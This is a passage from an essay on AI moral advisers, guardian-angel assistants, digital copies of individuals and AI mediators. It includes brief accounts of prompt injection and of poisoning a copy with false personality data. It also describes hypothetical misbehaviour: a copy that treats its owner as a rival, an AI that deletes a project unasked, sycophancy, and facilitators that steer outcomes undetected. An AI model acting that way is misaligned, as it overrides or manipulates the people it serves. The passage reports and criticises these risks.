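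Its advice is also relative to those principles. When the advisor tells someone what she ought to do, this means only that she ought to do it if these are her principles. Firth's observer, by contrast, was "absolute", meaning that its judgements didn't refer to what anyone in particular likes or believes. Giubilini and Savulescu call their design *quasi*-relativist because it wouldn't accept every principle. A panel of moral experts would install filters, so that a psychopath couldn't use it to plan a murder. Giubilini and Savulescu don't believe in relativism themselves, and hope that the advisor would gradually lead people towards more objective moral codes by showing them the full consequences of their actions.

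The filters can rule out acts that are right, since killing can be right when it is the only way to stop a bomber, and stealing can be right when someone is starving. Giubilini and Savulescu answer that such cases are rare, and that users would know not to consult the advisor about them. That is reasonable for a first version. But somebody must still choose the experts, and the experts must agree on the filters, so exhaustive enhancement's problem of disagreement remains on a smaller scale.

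Suppose Daniel set up his advisor two years ago and ranked honesty above comfort. It now recommends telling Ruth gently that her husband has died, and lists changing the subject as the next best option. Daniel had to choose the principles, and he still has to accept or reject the advice and act on it. Giubilini and Savulescu acknowledge that the advisor can't replace the feeling of approval that may be part of accepting a moral judgement. But Daniel doesn't have to work out why honesty leads to this recommendation, or ask whether he still ranks honesty first.

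### An assistant that questions

Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant would test the answers a user proposes and leave the final word to the user. It would begin without a list of values. Lara and Deckers compare it to a midwife, as Plato's Socrates compared himself, because it helps people reach their own judgement. Suppose Daniel says, "I should tell her the truth. She'll forget it in ten minutes, so it does no harm, and lying to someone is always disrespectful."

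The assistant would first check the facts. It might ask how he knows that Ruth's distress fades when the memory does, and look for research on this. Facts can't prove a moral judgement, but they can undermine one that relies on a false belief. The assistant would then ask what he means by "lying", and whether it includes changing the subject or asking Ruth to talk about how she met his father. For contested terms such as "person" or "death", Lara and Deckers want the assistant to draw on experts in ethics as well as dictionaries.

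The assistant would next check Daniel's logic, pointing out contradictions and common fallacies and asking him to resolve them. If he thinks lying is always disrespectful, for example, it would ask whether he was disrespectful to Ruth last month when he told her that her care costs less than it does so that she wouldn't worry. It would also tell him how the main ethical theories treat deception, and warn him if his view is far from common sense. That wouldn't settle the matter, but it would give him a reason to think again.

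The assistant could use sensors to detect that Daniel has slept for four hours and hasn't eaten, and suggest that this is a bad time to decide anything important. Once he had made a decision, it would help him act on it, for example by suggesting what to say. Lara later added an exercise in "cognitive empathy", which means imagining how another person thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help. Daniel would try to picture the evening as Ruth experiences it while she waits for a husband who is late and hasn't called.

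In this version, Daniel himself has to offer an answer, defend or revise it, make the decision and speak to his mother. He may finish with the view he started with, and the assistant won't tell him whether it is correct.

The assistant that Lara and Deckers propose is less neutral between values than they want it to be. Lara says it would be committed only to procedures of good reasoning, but by Lara and Deckers' own argument against exhaustive enhancement, the belief that consistency is good is itself a value judgement. They also want the assistant to ask for an ultimate criterion that makes all of a person's moral judgements coherent. A person can reasonably think that respect and happiness both matter and that neither reduces to anything deeper, but the assistant would press them to give up that view.

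Their plans for making the assistant persuasive are more worrying. They expect people to trust it more than a human conversation partner, and suggest increasing that trust by giving it a personality similar to the user's. Lara criticises nudges that bypass a person's reasoning, but a likeable personality could do the same. Daniel could give up his view because the assistant sounds like him rather than because it offers a better argument.

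The philosopher Jon Rueda, who favours the Socratic design, said in Nautilus' *Can AI help us be better people?* that nobody had yet developed the assistant commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara. Lara had said it could be built on GPT-3, an early language model. Users can now get a rough version by telling an ordinary chatbot to ask questions and withhold its opinion. Some products already coach people to reflect.

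### Does tailored advice respect autonomy?

Giubilini and Savulescu claim that their advisor would increase its user's autonomy because it would help her live by her own moral views. Lara disagrees, because he thinks autonomy requires a person to identify with her values after thinking about them, and to have the resolve to act on them. Someone who enters her values once and then accepts recommendations does little of that thinking.

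The adviser might keep applying principles that its user ought to revise. Daniel ranked honesty first before his mother started asking about his father, and the adviser still applies that ranking. He could change the setting at any time, but Lara and Deckers doubt that many people would. People are already reluctant to revise their values, and may be more reluctant when a reliable machine keeps basing its advice on them. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, who proposed an earlier version of the adviser, conceded that it might encourage deference more than "deeper reflection".

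Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice would make people think. They use the idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. A committed utilitarian, who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, might be advised to give away half her income. She could adjust her view while remaining a utilitarian and decide to give a third, or she could conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and look for another theory. Daniel might likewise be shocked by the advice to break the news to his mother for the fourth time in a day, and realise that he doesn't value honesty quite as he thought.

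The reply works when a principle produces uncomfortable advice, but not when a bad principle is convenient. For example, if a manager ranks loyalty to his family above fairness to strangers, his adviser may tell him to hire his cousin, which he already wanted to do. The advice doesn't surprise him, and filters against killing and stealing won't block it. A Socratic assistant would at least ask him how he would feel if he were one of the other applicants.

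Giubilini and Savulescu could add that question to their proposal. They already suggest that the adviser might propose other values and ask users what they want it to consider. An adviser that regularly challenged its settings would address much of the criticism, but it would also be slower and more annoying to use.

The disagreement is partly about what "autonomy" means. On the procedural account used here, the adviser can respect Daniel's autonomy, because he may well endorse having software apply principles he chose. But Lara has the better case on whether it improves his judgement, because the adviser does most of the judging itself.

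### Moral deskilling

Moral deskilling is the loss of skill in making moral decisions. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) explains her reasoning. Applying any moral rule takes judgement. Even a convinced utilitarian has to notice which features of a situation matter, and people learn to notice them by dealing with many situations. Losing the ability to read a map may be acceptable when satellite navigation replaces it, because map-reading is only a means of getting somewhere. But Vallor thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, and that people who couldn't act justly or compassionately without a machine would be "diminished as creatures".

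Lara expects the advisor's users to gain nothing, so that without it they would make the same decisions as before. Landes and colleagues warn that users might become worse at making moral decisions than they were before. Lara's criticism could be right even if this stronger one is wrong, because a person with an advisor still makes many moral decisions without consulting it, such as whether to interrupt a friend or how to speak to a tired child.

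The loss would also depend on what people ask. Working out which bin to use, or which eggs are really free-range, takes factual research and very little moral skill. An adviser that handled such questions would save time and weaken the user's judgement hardly at all. Daniel's problem is different, because the hard part is deciding how much the truth matters to someone who can't retain it. If he hands over many such questions, he loses the practice that Vallor has in mind.

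Landes and colleagues cite mixed evidence from other fields. One study linked habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory. Another found that professional Go players improved after studying how AI systems play. Neither finding transfers easily to morality. A driver learns whether she has arrived, and a Go player learns who won, but Daniel may never find out whether he gave his mother the right answer. Without that feedback, he could find it harder to learn from an AI and to notice if his own judgement was getting worse.

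Children could fail to develop moral skills in the first place, a problem called never-skilling, for example if a twelve-year-old asks an AI adviser about every quarrel. Rueda thinks society should be more protective of children for this reason, but he adds that good tools could also help them.

### Authority and inspiration

Landes and colleagues divide moral advisers into authority machines, whose advice users are meant to take at face value, and inspiration machines, which give users something to think about. They illustrate the difference with two friends deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case her belief depends on his reliability, or he can point at the window so that she sees the rain for herself.

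They give three reasons for preferring to help people see moral reasons for themselves over telling them what is right. First, someone who understands why stealing is wrong can deal with a new case, while someone who has only heard that it is wrong may not be able to. Second, people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, because they would otherwise be free-riding on everyone else's and might follow a mistaken authority. Third, acting virtuously means acting for the right reasons, which a person who merely follows advice may not have. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* similarly argues that technology should assist critical reflection, because reflection is part of what makes moral improvement worth having.

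Inspiration can also help when the language model is unreliable. Sonja is a scientist, and Rahij always jokes that she got her statistics wrong. One day the joke makes her check, and she finds a real mistake, though Rahij would have made the joke whether or not there was one. In the same way, an unreliable chatbot can raise a consideration that Daniel then examines for himself. But it can also inspire him to reach a false conclusion, so he needs some judgement before the method is safe.

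A machine can ask questions without inspiring its user to think. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as an instruction, and a flat statement can start someone thinking if she treats it as a claim to test. How the user treats the output matters as much as its form. Designers therefore have to give the machine enough credibility that people take its questions seriously, but not so much that they obey it. Lara and Deckers's plan to make their assistant more trusted than any human seems likely to give it too much.

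Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object to treating AI as an oracle. An oracle would already need to know the right answers, and people are still working many of them out. They think the same problem affects advisers that only assist human judgement. They propose using several AI interlocutors instead of a single mentor. Daniel might discuss his problem with one that defends honesty and another that defends kindness, then weigh their arguments himself. This would make it harder for one system to steer him through its choice of questions, but he could still simply do what most of them recommended.

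A practical weakness of the Socratic approach is that it takes effort. Lara admits that the questioning may confuse and discourage people, and that it will appeal mainly to those who already think an unexamined life isn't worth living. The manager who wants to hire his cousin probably wouldn't choose to use it. Landes and colleagues also note that people expect artificial assistants to make life easier.

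### When it is reasonable to delegate

People already take moral advice from priests, friends and parents, and few would say that all of them have given up their autonomy by doing so. Erler and Müller think the same considerations apply to human and artificial advisers. But they admit that their defence of Theodore, who left decisions about his savings to a trusted adviser, is less convincing for weighty moral choices.

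Erler and Müller consider a bolder defence, based on the philosopher Andy Clark's idea that a tool can become part of a person's mind. The tool must be reliably available, its information must be easy to reach, and the person must accept what it provides more or less automatically. If Theodore's moral adviser met these conditions, its reasoning would arguably be his own. They warn that the theory is controversial. The theory also fits badly with sound reliance, because it requires automatic acceptance, and a person who accepts advice automatically will accept wrong advice too.

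Their more moderate reply is that nobody has to obey an adviser blindly. Daniel could read its justification, compare it with his own view and then decide, which might enrich his thinking. Erler and Müller suggest that advisers should always give detailed reasons, and that a certification process could check their quality. For the artificial moral advisor, examiners could check whether a recommendation follows from the user's principles and the facts. That would be easier than agreeing on the right moral answers, which sounds hopeless. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that the idea of putting moral expertise into machines rests on assumptions that still need examination.

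Delegating a moral judgement to an AI adviser is easiest to defend when the user could have made the judgement herself, can follow the adviser's reasons, and still decides some hard cases without help. Such a user is choosing to save effort. Delegation is harder to defend for someone who has never learned to judge, because she can't tell whether her trust in the adviser makes sense.

### How to tell whether judgement has improved

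Lara calls it "foreseeable" that Socratic training would teach people to make decisions critically and without help. To test this forecast, researchers would need to give people new dilemmas some months after the training, without the AI, and compare those who had used a Socratic assistant with those who had used an adviser or nothing. Showing that a conversation changed people's minds wouldn't be enough, since their judgement might have got worse.

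There are no agreed answers to such dilemmas, but researchers could score whether people checked the facts, noticed who would be affected and applied their principles evenly. That scoring would favour the Socratic assistant, which trains those habits, and it would leave out motivation. Daniel could explain perfectly what he owes his mother and still pretend not to hear her when she asks again. Landes and colleagues count something as moral enhancement only if it makes people more willing to do what they ought to do, even when that requires some sacrifice. Lara and Deckers concede that their assistant can't correct motivation directly. They hope that good arguments, and virtual reality that makes distant people's lives more vivid, will do so indirectly. A fair test would therefore include situations in which participants have to give up money or time to act well.

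## How would a personal guardian step into everyday decisions?

A moral adviser can help only if its user thinks to consult it. Ines, writing late at night to the colleague who took credit for her work, has no doubts and so no reason to ask anyone. Two proposals published in 2026 would have an AI step in without waiting for a question. In one, the AI would watch for decisions its user is likely to regret. In the other, an AI trained as a copy of the user would handle many decisions for her.

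### Forethought's five tools

In January 2026, Forethought sketched five tools it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder" because each should help its user act more like the person she wants to be.

Three of the tools supply information. Aligned recommender systems would ask Ines, a few days after she read or watched something, whether it had been worth her time, and would choose new items based on her answers instead of how long she scrolled. A personalised learning system would plan a course around the gaps in her knowledge and fit short lessons into her day. Deep briefing would almost instantly summarise her options, the people affected and the facts that remain uncertain, work that takes a team of analysts days. She would still make the decision. Forethought expects people to check the analysis at first, since current models handle standard situations better than unusual ones.

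Reflection scaffolding is for decisions that are hard even when the person has enough information. Suppose Ines has a job offer in another city and keeps changing her mind. She and an AI coach would first agree on what kind of help she wants. The coach would use her journal, voice notes and calendar to build a "psychological map", a collection of facts and hypotheses about her, and store it encrypted on her own device. If she allowed it, the coach would also use video to detect her emotional reactions.

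Ines would then do most of the talking. The coach would ask a question or make an observation only when it seemed likely to help. It might point out, for example, that she has described the new job entirely in terms of what her father would think. The aim is to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she should want. She might then try an experiment, such as spending a working week in the new city, and discuss it with the coach on an agreed date. If her words suggested a mental health crisis, the coach would refer her to an expert.

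This resembles the Socratic assistant, but it deals with feelings and habits as well as arguments. It has the same weakness, since people with fixed beliefs might gain the most from it but are among the least likely to use it. Forethought worries particularly about decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories, whose blind spots could affect everyone else.

The guardian angel would run all the time on top of Ines's email, chat, documents and phone, so that it could help her at the moment of decision. It would first gather context, including what she has just typed, who will receive it, her relationship with them, the pressure in her calendar and her earlier commitments. Risk detectors would then check for common problems, such as legal, financial, ethical, privacy and interpersonal ones. Other detectors would check for signs of a "hot state", such as tiredness or hurry, in which she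 may not be fit to decide. The software would then match its response to the severity of the problem.

The software might have reason to warn Ines explicitly if she used the word "thief" in a message to forty people at 11.40 p.m., combined with unusually fast typing. It would have no reason to warn her about the same word in a joke to her sister. If it suggested alternatives, she could accept one with a single click, or discuss the message with the software to find another if none did what she wanted.

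### Learning what someone will endorse later

To choose its responses well, the guardian has to predict what Ines would endorse later, and she is an imperfect source of that information. Forethought's discussion of recommender systems notes that people may struggle to understand what they want, or to judge afterwards which items were useful to them. Developers may also need plenty of data on users' long-term preferences to build a good system, but need a good system to collect that data.

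Forethought suggests interviewing users occasionally and in depth, and using their answers to work out what everyday signals, such as clicks, reveal about their considered views. Developers could combine several measures so that the system doesn't optimize for one at the expense of the rest. They could also start with people who want the product enough to put up with clumsy questions.

This problem is harder for a guardian than for a news feed. If Ines heeds a warning and deletes her email, she never finds out whether sending it would have been a mistake or whether her colleague might have apologised. The clearest evidence comes from messages she sent despite a warning, and those may differ from the ones she held back. "Later" is also vague, because she may be glad of the delay the next morning but wish in ten years that she had spoken up. An AI that talks to her every day could also influence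 what she comes to endorse.

### Why most warnings could be false alarms

Even a detector that predicted regret quite well could be wrong most of the times it interrupted someone, because regrettable messages are rare. Suppose Ines sends 40 messages a day for 250 working days, or 10,000 a year, and would regret one in 500 of them. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the regrettable messages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

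- Ines writes 20 regrettable messages, and the detector flags 18 of them.
- She writes 9,980 harmless messages, and the detector flags 499 of them.
- She therefore gets 517 warnings, of which 18 are right, or about 3.5%.

Ines would see about two warnings a day, and a justified one roughly every three weeks. She might start dismissing them unread, which would be correct about 28 times out of 29, but she would then miss the 18 justified warnings each year. If she obeyed every warning instead, she would delay or rewrite 499 good messages a year. Sound reliance would require her to tell the good warnings from the bad, which neither habit does. Forethought gives no figures, but it accepts that guardian angels probably need to be highly reliable before users will tolerate them.

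Reducing false alarms would improve the detector's accuracy when it issues a warning far more than catching more of the regrettable messages would. If it flagged 0.5% of harmless messages instead of 5%, about 27% of its warnings would be right. Catching all 20 regrettable messages, while still flagging 5% of harmless ones, would raise that share only to 3.9%.

Context helps too, because regrettable messages are more common in some situations than in others. Suppose Ines would regret one in 20 of the messages she writes to large groups while tired. If the original detector checked only those messages, almost half its warnings would be right, but it would miss every mistake in her other messages.

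The detector can still check every message but interrupt less often if it grades its responses. Suppose it gives an explicit warning only when its confidence is high, which happens with half of the regrettable messages and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Any other message it flags gets a faint mark in the margin, which Ines can open or ignore.

| Response | Regrettable messages | Harmless messages | Share of responses that are right |
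|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit warning | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Faint mark | 8 | 489 | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 2 | 9,481 | not applicable |

Ines now gets about 20 explicit warnings a year and has good reason to read them, but she will probably overlook the faint marks on the other eight regrettable messages. Designers could reduce this risk by weighing the possible damage as well as its likelihood. A message with a 2% chance of ending a career may deserve a question even though one with the same chance of containing a typing error doesn't.

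### A copy that acts for its owner

In *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern (2026) proposes training a language model to imitate one person's personality, values and preferences, then letting it act for that person rather than only give warnings. He describes phoning his great-aunt and finding her voicemail full every time. She had received so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself to answer, and screened all callers through her daughter. He fears that AI-generated scams will soon put him in the same position.

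Gwern thinks ordinary chatbots can't do the daughter's job, partly because their makers freeze them after training. A user can spend an hour correcting one without changing the underlying model. Memory features don't solve this, he says, because they typically store simple facts such as the city where the user lives.

Gwern's alternative is to change the model itself. Developers would avoid the usual assistant personality and train a model on all the available data about one person, such as her emails and chat logs. The model would learn to predict what she would write next. Gwern expects it to pick up her values because they help predict her words.

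The training would then continue for as long as she used the copy. In a technique called dynamic evaluation, the system adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, as new text arrives. A correction that Ines made today could still affect the copy next year. Training on new material can also erase what a model learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Gwern considers this problem largely solved for large models, as long as developers mix in a little old data. But in the LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay, one reader points out that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still regards forgetting as a major barrier to useful AI, and another doubts that a constantly retrained model could compete with the best models with fixed weights.

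The copy would also ask Ines questions when it was unsure. The system could estimate its uncertainty by running several separately trained versions and comparing their predictions. If they all predicted that Ines would decline an invitation, the copy could decline it for her. If they disagreed, it would ask her and train on her answer. The system could also choose the questions whose answers would reveal the most. Gwern thinks this would teach it far more than passively recording her life, because daily life is repetitive. Ines would get many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day. He doesn't want the number to reach zero, because he wouldn't trust a copy that never asked.

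Ines would mainly decide what was worth doing, much as a chief executive does, while the copy directed other AI agents to do it. Gwern's target is a hundredfold increase in productivity. He says the copy must amplify its owner instead of replacing her, must not steer her towards anyone else's values, and should help her develop her own ideals. He estimates that continual retraining would more than triple the running cost, and advises designers to plan for a system costing over $1,000 a month.

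### Would a copy resist scams?

Gwern argues that a copy of Ines should be more secure than an ordinary assistant, which will follow instructions from almost anyone. An attacker can hide a command in an email, and the assistant may carry it out. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The copy should instead treat the email much as Ines would. She has no reason to send her passwords to a stranger in Russia, so the copy shouldn't either, however forcefully the email was worded. If her wishes were unclear, the copy could ask her. It could also screen her incoming messages for scams.

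Gwern presents this resistance as speculation. A LessWrong reader of Gwern's essay agrees that the crude password attack would fail but expects attackers to find other methods, such as a message disguised as new information about the owner's personality. The reader thinks any personality is a thin layer over a model that continues whatever text it receives, so some text will always make it behave in unintended ways. Continual retraining could make the effects of such an attack last longer, because the false information might become part of the model.

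An accurate copy could also share its owner's weaknesses. A perfect copy of Gwern's great-aunt would be no better at spotting scams than she is. Gwern answers that the copy should imitate its owner's output "but with higher quality". Another LessWrong reader of his essay objects that this phrase leaves out nearly all of the difficulty, because if developers could make the copy more intelligent while preserving its owner's values and keeping it on her side, they would already have solved most of the problem of making AI safe.

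A copy also might not be on its owner's side, though Gwern calls it an ally "by definition". Copying a wish can change whom the wish is about. If Ines wants to be the best designer in her firm, a copy with the same wish might seek that position for itself and treat her as a rival. In andsoitis's Hacker News thread on *Guardian Angels*, one reader joked that his digital twin would decide he was an inefficient version of itself.

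### The person now or the person later

Forethought's guardian tries to predict the choice that Ines would endorse later, whereas Gwern's copy imitates Ines as she is. An accurate copy might send the email that night. Gwern could reply that Ines dislikes humiliating people, and that the copy could learn this from years of her calmer messages. If the copy was unsure, it could ask her, but she may give a different answer at midnight than at nine in the morning.

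One LessWrong reader of Gwern's essay asks whether a copy should find better odds for a woman addicted to sports betting or help her stop. The reader also imagines someone with growing religious doubts, who wants help staying committed at one time and help leaving at another. Aiming for what the person would later endorse gives a fairly clear answer about the betting if the woman would be glad to have stopped. It is less useful for the religious doubts, because the person may later endorse whichever choice they make.

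A copy could also make it harder for its owner to change. Another reader gives the example of an AI that deletes a project because it predicts the owner will never finish it. The deletion makes the prediction come true, even if she would have returned to it a month later. This reader has tried training models on their own behaviour and reports extremely biased results. They found no way to tell a model that matched their goals from a sycophantic one, which agreed with or flattered them at the expense of good advice.

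Gwern requires the copy to help its owner develop, to prevent stagnation, and continual retraining would let it follow changes she made herself. But the more of her correspondence and work it took over, the less new behaviour of hers it would have to learn from. Several LessWrong readers want the AI to challenge its owner. One proposes a "Guardian Devil" that would criticise her plans and tell her which were not worth pursuing. Another has made a chatbot flatter them less by describing where they would benefit from criticism, but doubts that most people know themselves well enough to do this.

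### Consent, privacy and payment

Some people don't want this kind of help. In the forum thread *Forethought on AI for wisdom*, a reader dismisses the idea as "AI nag-ware" and prefers private reflection and conversations with trusted people. If Ines installs a guardian herself, her consent answers the charge of paternalism. That defence may not apply if her employer installs it. Forethought suggests that organisations in finance, law and healthcare might adopt guardians early to prevent costly mistakes, but an employer could regard Ines's considered decision to report her manager to a regulator as one of those mistakes.

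Gwern doesn't want developers to impose their values on the owner, and writes that the owner's ethics are not the developer's problem. But that freedom could harm other people. When a Hacker News reader asked whether his method could copy a successful scammer, another replied that amplifying the scammer's scams seemed to be part of the proposal. Forethought acknowledges that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, but is inclined to think it is better overall when people make better choices by their own standards.

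Both designs would need a great deal of private information, some of it about people who never agreed to share it, such as everyone who writes to Ines. Forethought would keep the data on her device where possible. Gwern expects copies to run on dedicated, tamper-proof machines in the cloud, with encrypted connections and a way for owners to check what the machines are running. He thinks home computers are vulnerable to thieves and depend on internet connections that often fail, and that few people want to maintain their own servers.

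These protections don't make the data less attractive to attackers. One LessWrong reader of Gwern's essay calls a full digital copy the most valuable target in cyberspace, because it would combine a person's knowledge with her documents and passwords. Another warns that attackers who broke into the servers could turn the owner's defences against her.

The reader who described the copy as a target suggests replacing it with several "partials", each with limited information and powers. A partial that did Ines's shopping couldn't settle a lawsuit, and one that handled a lawsuit would have only the information needed for that case. Dividing the copy would limit the damage from a break-in, but each partial would lack useful context. One that saw only her work email couldn't take into account that she had been up for two nights with a sick child.

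The company running the system could misuse it even if no outsider broke in. Forethought explains that ad-funded platforms earn more when people consume more, so they might resist add-ons that filter their feeds for the user's benefit. Gwern would sell subscriptions and treat the time owners spend with the product as a drawback. He would also give the founders enough voting power to keep control after outsiders invest. Subscriptions remove the incentive to increase consumption, but owners would still depend on the founders' good intentions, and few people could afford a subscription at $1,000 a month.

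If those intentions changed, the company would already have the means to manipulate people. Software that can detect when Ines is too tired to write to a colleague could also be used to find when she is easiest to sell to. Forethought's "fallen angels" might therefore need only a change of goal. Forethought hopes that a good track record and clear information about sources and security would help users decide whether to trust a guardian. One LessWrong reader suggests that the AI should show owners the source code behind each of its functions, but the code would reveal little about behaviour that a neural network had learned in training.

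### What people have built and tested

The heated-email guard is closest to existing products. According to *PersonaMail* (2026), most current email tools let people choose from a list of tones, and commercial products can rewrite, extend or shorten selected text. These features run only when the user asks for them, while Forethought's guard would have to detect the problem itself.

Researchers have tested digital copies of individuals more thoroughly, with discouraging results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each person's digital twin by giving a language model that person's answers to over 500 questions. They then put new questions to the people and their twins in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close an answer was to the person's, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model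 given only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and religion, and 0.734 for a model given no personal information.

The extra information helped somewhat more with predicting how people differed from one another. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged about 0.20, up from 0.15 for the demographic version but still weak. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins behaved too rationally, which would be a serious fault in a guardian that has to anticipate its owner's mistakes.

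An earlier study that Peng and colleagues discuss had more encouraging results. Researchers built twins from two-hour interviews and tested them on a standard social survey. The twins reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own earlier answers. But the data is not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, used people's Facebook posts, which are closer to the material Gwern has in mind. They gave the posts to language models and had each model complete a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote them. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and longer extracts didn't reliably reduce the errors. The models did better with people whose scores were near the middle of the range than with those who scored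 very high or low. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are well behind today's best, so newer ones might do better.

These experiments don't refute Gwern's argument that giving a frozen model someone's personal data won't produce a good copy of that person. They also don't support his remedy, continually retraining a model on one person, because neither group tried it. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation", since no set of data fully captures a person. That loss may be acceptable in market research, where twins need only produce realistic overall results, but it matters more when one twin is answering Ines's email.

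Gwern has founded a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to pursue the idea, and in summer 2026 he was exploring a prototype based on himself, the Gwern Branwen Transformer. Its training text would include more than a million of his chat messages. He planned to test how well it predicted recent comments withheld from its training data, and whether it could turn a one-sentence topic into an essay he could publish without heavy revision. Neither test would measure whether he makes better decisions with the copy than without it. His essay reports no results, and he rates his confidence in it only as "possible". Few people have left as much writing to train on.

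## Can AI help groups and societies reason together?

An AI guardian that monitors one person's email can't settle an argument between neighbours. Suppose five people on Mill Lane have to tell the council whether to close their street to through traffic. Three are in favour because cars speed past the school. Two are against, and one of them, Tom, falsely writes that a closure in the next town delayed ambulances. An AI could draft a position all five accept, correct Tom's mistake, or give the street a better way to check where claims come from.

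### How the Habermas Machine writes a shared statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, mainly at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Participants each interact with the machine privately and never talk to each other.

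Each neighbour would spend five minutes writing a short opinion. One language model would then draft many possible group statements. A second model, called a reward model, would use each neighbour's opinion to predict how much that neighbour would agree with each draft. The system would turn these predictions into five rankings of the drafts and combine them in a simulated election, using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

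The neighbours would then rank the leading drafts themselves and privately criticise the winner. Tom might complain that it ignores his father, who needs a car to reach the clinic. The machine would write new drafts that take the criticisms into account. The neighbours would rank these, then choose between the first winner and the new one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

None of these steps checks facts. If Tom's claim about ambulances helps to win his agreement, it could end up in the statement.

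### What the 2024 trials found

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 adults in the UK, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare it with human mediators, they recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained these mediators and paid them a bonus for each statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

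That is a modest advantage over amateurs, who also had no chance to revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

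The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a three–two split scores 20 and a four–one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly the effect of one person in every fifth group switching to the majority. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

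When 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, their agreement stayed the same. But groups also converged when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the benefit may come from this kind of mediation rather than from AI specifically.

The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, matching the minority's average share of the group, and its revised statements raised this to 36%. People's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

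### Mediation since 2024

Later experiments have been less encouraging about ordinary chatbots. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 879 people into groups of three and asked them to divide a total of $7,200 in real money between charities. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the final payout. Each group had five minutes to discuss its choices in a live chat. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, some discussions had no facilitator and others had an AI that either summarised the conversation or watched for problems such as people agreeing too soon.

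The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, although the study was designed to be large enough to detect a small effect. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone. But the transcripts showed that people's shares of the conversation remained about as unequal as before.

The facilitators also shifted the allocation to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI steered the result. If participants can't detect this influence, their satisfaction is poor evidence that a mediator is neutral.

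These results don't refute the earlier ones, because the Habermas Machine used models trained for the task, and its users wrote in private and had time to criticise its drafts. Adding a general chatbot to a meeting may not produce similar results.

Some organisers already use AI for the simpler job of running a discussion. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes events in six middle-income countries, where people discussed policies on drug-resistant infections in online groups of eight to ten. The software queued speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude. Participants also read briefing materials and questioned human experts, so a change in their opinions wouldn't show what the software had contributed.

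*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), a review by Tessler, Evans and colleagues, warns that a system seeking approval from thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. People would also struggle to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included views nobody had expressed. The review suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in stages that people can inspect. It also warns that participants could learn to misstate their views to influence the outcome. Tom, for example, might pretend to oppose even a speed limit so that the compromise ends up closer to what he wants.

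Reading and writing would still take people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That would let more people take part, but they would have to trust their representatives and would get less practice dealing with disagreement themselves.

### Correcting false beliefs

Unlike a mediator, an AI that argued with Tom about the ambulances would aim to change his belief, whether or not the group agreed. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports a well-known test of this approach. People who believed a conspiracy theory explained their reasons to a chatbot, which answered with evidence chosen to address them. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This result was important because many people had assumed that facts hardly affect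 such beliefs. But most participants still believed the theory to some degree, and all of them had agreed to take part in the conversation.

Public corrections can reach people who would never start such a conversation. In the Community Notes system on the social network X, users write notes that add context to misleading posts. A note appears with a post only if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. In December 2025, Forethought reported that notes written by bots had begun to appear on X under the same human approval process. Bots could get a correction to readers before a false post spreads widely, whereas a human volunteer might need hours to write one.

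Forethought proposes extending such notes across the whole internet. AI would write the notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so notes could appear before anyone voted. Readers' votes would then serve as a check. Forethought estimates that this would cost one to ten cents per post, which is trivial for a post that thousands of people read. It presents the plan as a sketch and reports no test of whether the notes would make readers' beliefs more accurate.

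Like the Habermas Machine, this system would choose text by predicting what people will approve of. Approval from people who usually disagree is a better sign of accuracy than approval from one side, because a note that only pleases one side should not win the other's approval. But people on both sides can share a mistake. If nearly everyone on Mill Lane had heard the ambulance story, they might reject a true note about it.

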